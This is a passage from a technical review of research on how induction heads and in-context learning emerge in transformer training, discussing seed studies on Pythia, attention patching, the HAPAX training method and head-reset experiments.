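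Musat and colleagues suggest that a large β″ helps the layer 1–2 circuit indirectly, by strengthening the layer 2–3 circuit, which holds back the layer 1–3 circuit. Their evidence is the training curves of 12 runs, so the explanation is still tentative. Holding α′ at zero would be a good test, since the layer 2–3 circuit could then barely develop. If a large β″ still helped the layer 1–2 circuit, the explanation would be wrong.

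The boundary between the layer 1–2 and layer 1–3 circuits was blurred, which makes sense if they help each other. The blurring may also come partly from the measurement, which assigns every run to a single circuit even if training has produced a mixture of two.

Most of the map also lies far from an ordinary initialisation. In a random matrix of width 256 whose entries are typically about 1/16 in size, the component along any one unit direction is also typically about 1/16, a tenth of the largest values tried here. All seven directions would start with small random components, alongside many thousands of other weights. The experiment shows that starting weights can decide which induction circuit forms in a simplified network, but not how often they do so in practice.

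The retraining test would be worth repeating on this network. Switching off any one of its three heads leaves only one possible circuit, so the experimenter would know in advance which heads should take over. ICL might emerge sooner than usual if the switched-off head had been part of a competing circuit.

### When the starting weights predict the winner

The outcome is easier to predict when the competitors don't share parts. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network without attention to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 23. At initialisation, the random weights of each of its 512 neurons are a mixture of waves at all 11 possible frequencies. By the end of training, each neuron's weights followed a single wave at one of those frequencies.

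Within a neuron, the winning frequency typically started with large, well-aligned waves in the input and output weights. Alignment matters because a frequency's growth rate depends on the cosine of the misalignment. A wave 60 degrees out of alignment grows at half the rate of a perfectly aligned one of the same size, and one 90 degrees out doesn't grow until training has rotated it. For small starting weights and a simplified activation function, He and colleagues proved that the frequency that starts largest and best aligned wins.

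The proof was possible because each frequency in each neuron develops independently early in training. Induction circuits don't develop this way, since a change in one layer alters what the next layer can usefully learn. Size is therefore not enough to predict which circuit will form. A better predictor would also have to include how well each circuit's parts fit together and which parts it shares with competing circuits.

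The modular addition network also supports the assignment claim. Its random initial weights determine which frequency each neuron represents, but the network is wide enough that each frequency is represented by some neurons, and it learns the task whichever neurons those are.

Correctly predicting which circuit forms first may not identify the heads that matter later. The three-layer runs stopped soon after a circuit had formed, so they couldn't show whether it would last. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed induction heads through the whole of training in three language models with about a billion parameters each. It reports that most of the final induction heads appeared within about the first 1% of training, but many other heads that behaved like induction heads at that stage, including some of the strongest, later stopped doing so.

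Only about a third of the heads that appeared in the early or final set appeared in both. If the two sets were the same size, about half of the early induction heads would have lost the role by the end of training. Starting weights might still determine which heads form the first induction circuits in such models, but later training evidently changes the set a great deal.

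## Evidence from language models: seeds, patched attention and altered training

In small networks, experimenters could change one thing while holding the data and most of the weights fixed. With language models, they have mostly compared whole training runs, most simply runs with different seeds. Baherwani and colleagues examined ten runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, to find when in training each model learned to repeat a string.

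### Ten seeds at each size

The prompt contained a string ending in 9, followed by the same string without the 9. A model passed if 9 was its most likely next token at the end of training, after 143,000 steps. For each model that passed, the experimenters searched the saved checkpoints for the earliest one that answered correctly.

All ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned the task, while some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but models of the same size learned it at very different times. These results build on work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that on many tasks, models of one size tended either to solve the task reliably or to fail it completely, depending on the seed. The share that solved it rose with size.

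Each of the ten seeds set both the starting weights and the make-up of the training batches, according to *PolyPythias* by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), who trained nine of the ten models at each size. Baherwani and colleagues describe the seeds as different initialisations, but differences between seeds can't show on their own that the starting weights decide whether a small model ever learns to copy a string. The training software shuffles documents before joining them into sequences, so runs with different seeds saw different sequences, not just the same ones in a different order. One could separate the two influences by training every combination of three sets of starting weights and three orderings of the data, which would take nine runs per size.

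A model can also fail this task and still have ICL. In an easier test, the model only had to complete a word that had already appeared, by following "atten" with "tion", and even the smaller models learned this early. The main results use one prompt per task, but Baherwani and colleagues found that emergence times differed between prompts for the same task. Their comparison of several copying prompts in the largest model included only the seven of ten seeds that solved every prompt.

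The seed looks less important in broader measurements, where it seems to affect which questions a model gets right more than how well it does overall. Across 50 runs, van der Wal and colleagues found that multiple-choice accuracy followed much the same course whatever the seed, with most of the improvement after about step 1,000. Only two runs stood out, both of them 410-million-parameter models with sudden spikes in training loss. Individual answers varied more, with models of the same size but different seeds agreeing at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

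Baherwani and colleagues suggest that larger models are more reliable because they have more heads, each with an independent chance of learning useful patterns. The 14-million-parameter model has 24 heads and the 160-million-parameter one has 144. By a rough calculation, if every head had the same independent chance of learning the pattern and half of the smaller models failed, each head's chance would be about 2.8%, and only 1.6% of the larger models would fail. However, the larger models are also wider and deeper, and a head's success could depend on chance differences in the data as easily as on its starting weights.

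### When induction heads begin to form

The heads themselves appear on a much more regular schedule than correct answers to a single prompt. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained GPT-2 models with many combinations of batch size and context length. They fed each model a random sequence twice in a row and measured how strongly each head attended to the token after the earlier match. This is the head's prefix-matching score. They then recorded when the best score in the model began to rise. With B sequences in a batch and C tokens in each sequence, the number of training steps before that point is roughly

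U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps before the heads begin to form by 23%, and doubling the context length cuts it by 35%. Because each step then covers twice as much text, the model processes 55% more tokens before that point in the first case and 30% more in the second. For Pythia, which uses batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens.

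Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, had no significant effect on this timing. Repeating six of the settings with three seeds changed the timing only slightly. The reported correlation of 0.986 makes the formula look a little better than it is, because the correlation is between predicted and observed numbers of tokens, and B and C enter both directly.

Size may still affect how quickly the heads strengthen once they have started. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, retrained four small Pythia models and saved frequent checkpoints to follow one induction head in each. The head was fairly strong by about step 2,000 in the 14-million-parameter model and by about step 800 in the 160-million-parameter model. The smallest model is below the size range that Aoyama and colleagues tested.

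Induction heads can form at regular times even though correct answers appear at irregular times, because a correct answer also requires the heads to be strong enough to outweigh everything else that affects the model's prediction for that prompt. Much of the variation between Pythia seeds may therefore arise after induction heads have formed, in which case it is weak evidence about what the starting weights contained.

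Whether induction heads form depends on the training text. In the GPT-2 experiments, none formed within a billion tokens when the context was 16 tokens or shorter. Aoyama and colleagues also generated artificial text in which they controlled how often a token recurred and how often the same token followed it again. Induction heads formed when 10% of tokens were recurrences and 90% of those had the same continuation. They did not form when 90% of tokens were recurrences and only 10% of those had the same continuation, although both texts contained equally many recurrences with the same continuation.

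### Patching attention just before emergence

Baherwani and colleagues also examined what a model lacks just before it learns a task. They took the first checkpoint that answered a prompt correctly and the saved checkpoint before it. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded every head's attention pattern. They then ran the prompt through the earlier checkpoint while forcing a single head to use its pattern from the later one. The head's values and all other weights came from the earlier checkpoint.

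After testing each head this way, they selected the 16 that most increased the probability of the right answer, leaving out heads that had only learned to attend more to the first token. Patching all 16 together recovered most of the ability, and patching fewer recovered less. In the repetition task, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token it should copy, as in an induction circuit.

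The earlier checkpoint must already have been able to turn attention to a token into a prediction of that token. This agrees with the clamping experiments in small networks, where a network given the correct attention pattern learned copying smoothly. But the patch supplies much of the answer, because the attention pattern was recorded on the same prompt and already marks the token to copy. The experimenters also chose the heads by their effect on that prompt, so testing those heads on new prompts would be more convincing.

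This doesn't show that the ability was latent at step zero, though one could fairly call it latent at the earlier checkpoint, where most of the circuit was in place and only the attention was missing. For most of training, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and each step covers about 2.1 million tokens. The earlier checkpoint can therefore be two billion tokens behind the later one. It may already have trained on many times that amount, so everything the patch relied on had time to develop.

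Patching the same attention patterns into the untrained network would test whether the rest of the circuit exists from the start. The patch would very probably fail, because a head with random value and output matrices is as likely to suppress the token it attends to as to promote it. Patching every checkpoint from step zero would be more informative, because it would show when the rest of the network became able to use those patterns.

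### A trained layer inside an untrained model

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, patched an untrained language model, inserting a layer's output instead of attention patterns. The model had a billion parameters and 16 layers, each with eight heads. After 5,000 training steps, layer 4 was the first with a strong previous-token head. They inserted that layer's output from the partly trained model into the same model at initialisation, then measured how the later heads, whose weights were still random, attended to a repeated sequence.

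The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three highest-scoring heads after the patch were also among the top five at the end of normal training. Strong induction heads in the trained model score above 0.8, so none of the three was close to working as one at initialisation. But this is the most direct sign of a head start in a language model, and the overlap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If all 88 heads above layer 4 were equally likely to finish in the top five, three particular heads would all do so about once in 11,000 times.

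That calculation overstates the evidence if the patch and training both favour heads in certain layers. In the extreme case where all of these heads were in one layer of eight, the same overlap would happen by chance 18% of the time.

The patched layer may also have adapted to those heads. The model could already copy random sequences with 93.7% accuracy by step 5,000, so layer 4 had trained for a long time alongside working induction heads. It may have shifted towards directions that the heads' starting weights could read, as first layers seem to have done in the small-network transplants. Inserting layer 4 from a model with different starting weights could test this. If the same heads still ranked highest, the advantage would come from the heads themselves rather than from their fit with a layer that had trained alongside them.

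Baherwani and colleagues briefly trained 160-million-parameter models on artificial sequences of brackets or cellular-automaton patterns before training them on ordinary text, using four random seeds for the starting weights. These models tended to learn in-context repetition sooner than models trained only on text from the same starting weights, even counting the extra training tokens. The advantage did not extend consistently to completing numbered lists, and four seeds are few for a measurement this variable. Still, random weights evidently lack something useful that brief training on meaningless sequences can supply.

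### Building the previous token into the keys

In their 2022 paper, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a head could see the previous token without help from an earlier layer. They mixed each position's key with the key before it:

k′ⱼ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own α, which the function σ turns into a number between zero and one. In the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", the key at the position of 0 now contains information about A, while the value there still comes from 0. A single head can therefore match the final A to that key and copy the 0.

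With these smeared keys, even one-layer models went through the transition and acquired ICL, and deeper models went through it earlier than usual. Much of the normal delay therefore seems to come from having to coordinate heads in two layers. Similarly, supplying finished parts of the circuit shortened the plateau in small networks. If random weights already contained a matching pair of heads, the smeared keys would have sped up the transition much less.

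### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues changed the training signal but not the architecture. Their method, HAPAX, omits the loss on any token that an induction circuit could predict. If "Buenos Aires" appears twice in a passage, for example, the second "Aires" doesn't count towards the loss, though it stays in the model's input. This rule excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss. For comparison, they trained an ordinary one-billion-parameter model on the same text from the same starting weights.

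The experimenters tested copying with sequences of 25 random tokens. At step 5,000, the ordinary model was 93.7% accurate and the HAPAX model 13.3%. A control model whose training ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, reached 93.5%, so having fewer tokens to learn from did not cause the drop. HAPAX did not eliminate copying, and when training ended at step 19,900, the HAPAX model's accuracy was about a third of the ordinary model's.

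In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads passed a prefix-matching score of 0.8 at some point, and their scores rose suddenly. In the HAPAX model only one head did, and its score rose gradually over 1,800 steps. Two more pairs of runs with other seeds gave similar results, with eight or nine heads in the ordinary models and one or two in the HAPAX models. The same starting weights and text can therefore lead to many strong induction heads or hardly any. The starting weights may favour certain heads for the role, but whether those heads develop depends heavily on what the loss rewards.

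HAPAX also effectively penalises copying. A token counts towards the loss only if it has not followed the current token earlier in the context, so a model that copies an earlier continuation is always wrong on these tokens. This probably explains why six of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two of ten in the ordinary model. Şahin and colleagues suggest that the remaining prefix matching may partly reflect tendencies the heads had at initialisation. A simpler explanation is that the HAPAX loss itself trains some heads to find earlier continuations so that the model can rule them out.

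### Tasks whose answer is not in the input

Some few-shot tasks don't involve copying. For instance, a prompt may list five countries with their capitals, and the model has to give the capital of a sixth. Şahin and colleagues call such tasks abstractive and tested 34 of them on models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracies.

| Tasks | Ordinary, 1B | HAPAX, 1B | Ordinary, 2.8B | HAPAX, 2.8B |
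|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 23.0% | 25.2% |
| All 34, correct answer never among the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% | 18.4% | 30.3% |
| Translating single words (8 tasks) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| Word forms, synonyms and antonyms (4 tasks) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 36.1% | 41.8% |
| Questions about whole passages (3 tasks) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 41.2% | 23.2% |

Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples and a model can score well by repeating it. The second row shows results without this shortcut, and HAPAX is well ahead. But that test unfairly favours a model that has learned not to repeat itself. In the sentiment task, the larger HAPAX model scored 28.8% with ordinary examples and 86.7% when all five examples had the opposite label. It may just have been avoiding the label it had seen.

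The translation and word-form tasks are a fairer test, since their answers rarely repeat and excluding the correct answer hardly changes the scores. HAPAX did better on both groups at both model sizes. Accuracy on most of the 34 tasks also improved when the number of examples rose from one to five, so the models were using the examples and not only their stored knowledge. When the answer had to come from the input, as in choosing the first of three words, the ordinary 2.8-billion-parameter model was significantly better on all 28 tasks.

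HAPAX models thus learned abstractive tasks about as well as ordinary models, and at about the same point in training, without suddenly forming many induction heads. The ICL score, which compares the loss late in a passage with the loss early on, improved suddenly in the ordinary model but got worse in the HAPAX model. On tokens that copying could not predict, neither model showed a jump in the score, and the two did not differ significantly. The jump that researchers have often taken as the start of ICL therefore mostly reflects models learning to copy.

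HAPAX left one strong induction head and many weak ones, so these results don't show that models can solve abstractive tasks without any induction heads. A stricter version also ignored repeats of similar tokens, such as the same word with and without a space before it, and lowered copying accuracy by 89%. It averaged only 10.9% on the abstractive tasks, but it also excluded more than half of all tokens from the loss, so it may have done worse because it had less to learn from.

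Function-vector heads, some of which begin as induction heads in ordinary models, still formed under HAPAX and contributed to abstractive performance. This suggests that a function-vector head need not start as a strong induction head; a weak one might be enough. Findings about how starting weights affect induction circuits may therefore not apply to abstractive tasks, which depend more on function-vector heads.

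### Removing data and resetting heads

Chen and colleagues estimated how much each training sample contributed to a particular induction head. The most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and meaningless repeated strings. When the researchers retrained the models without the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, the head formed more slowly. Removing the same number of random samples had almost no effect.

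The heads eventually reached about the same strength with or without the influential samples. In another test, the head's score still rose when the experimenters ignored a random 95% of samples during part of training. No small set of examples seems to trigger the circuit. Chen and colleagues also found that the ICL score rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads, which they take as causal evidence that these heads support ICL. Given the HAPAX results, this is mainly evidence that the heads support copying.

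In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads kept their roles under these interventions. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads stopped behaving as induction heads, including one whose score fell by 0.26. Chen and colleagues think other heads may have taken over this role, but call the observation preliminary. If so, this compensation happened during training, whereas in small networks, redundancy allowed other heads to compensate immediately after an ablation.

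Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried acting on the heads directly by adding a penalty for prefix matching to the loss. The heads stopped attending to the usual position, but the model still learned to copy by reading the same information from a neighbouring position. Like the small networks, the language model learned another way to do the task when the task still helped it predict the training data.

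They then reset heads in a model with 160 million parameters, giving a head new random weights whenever its prefix-matching score passed 0.3. Induction heads kept forming, and about three times as many heads as usual passed a score of 0.25. When they also cleared the optimiser's stored information about the reset heads, training stalled and the scores of all the heads rose.

Of these experiments, the resets are the most similar to the retraining test on the small network. They suggest that induction heads do not depend on one particular set of starting weights, since heads given new random weights could become induction heads. But the rest of the model had already trained by the time of the first reset, and any previous-token heads were still in place, so the new heads had an easier task than heads at step zero. The resets may also have increased the number of induction heads by stopping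 the leading heads before they had removed the error that trains the others.

None of these studies retrained a language model from its original starting weights with its eventual induction heads switched off from the first step, so every result in the outcome table for this clamp, from no emergence to no change, is still possible for language models. Given the resets and the small-network results, other heads would most likely take over, perhaps after a short delay.

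The experiment should take little compute for copying, because induction heads form within about the first 2,000 steps even in the smallest Pythia models. The experimenter would need to choose the heads soon after they form, since many later stop working as induction heads. The result would also need to be compared with switching off random heads in the same layers. Repeating the experiment with several sets of starting weights and the same order of data would show how much the outcome depends on initialisation. Abstractive tasks would require longer runs and larger models. When the correct answer was missing from the examples, accuracy on those tasks stayed below 3% until step 3,000 in the two additional pairs of HAPAX runs.
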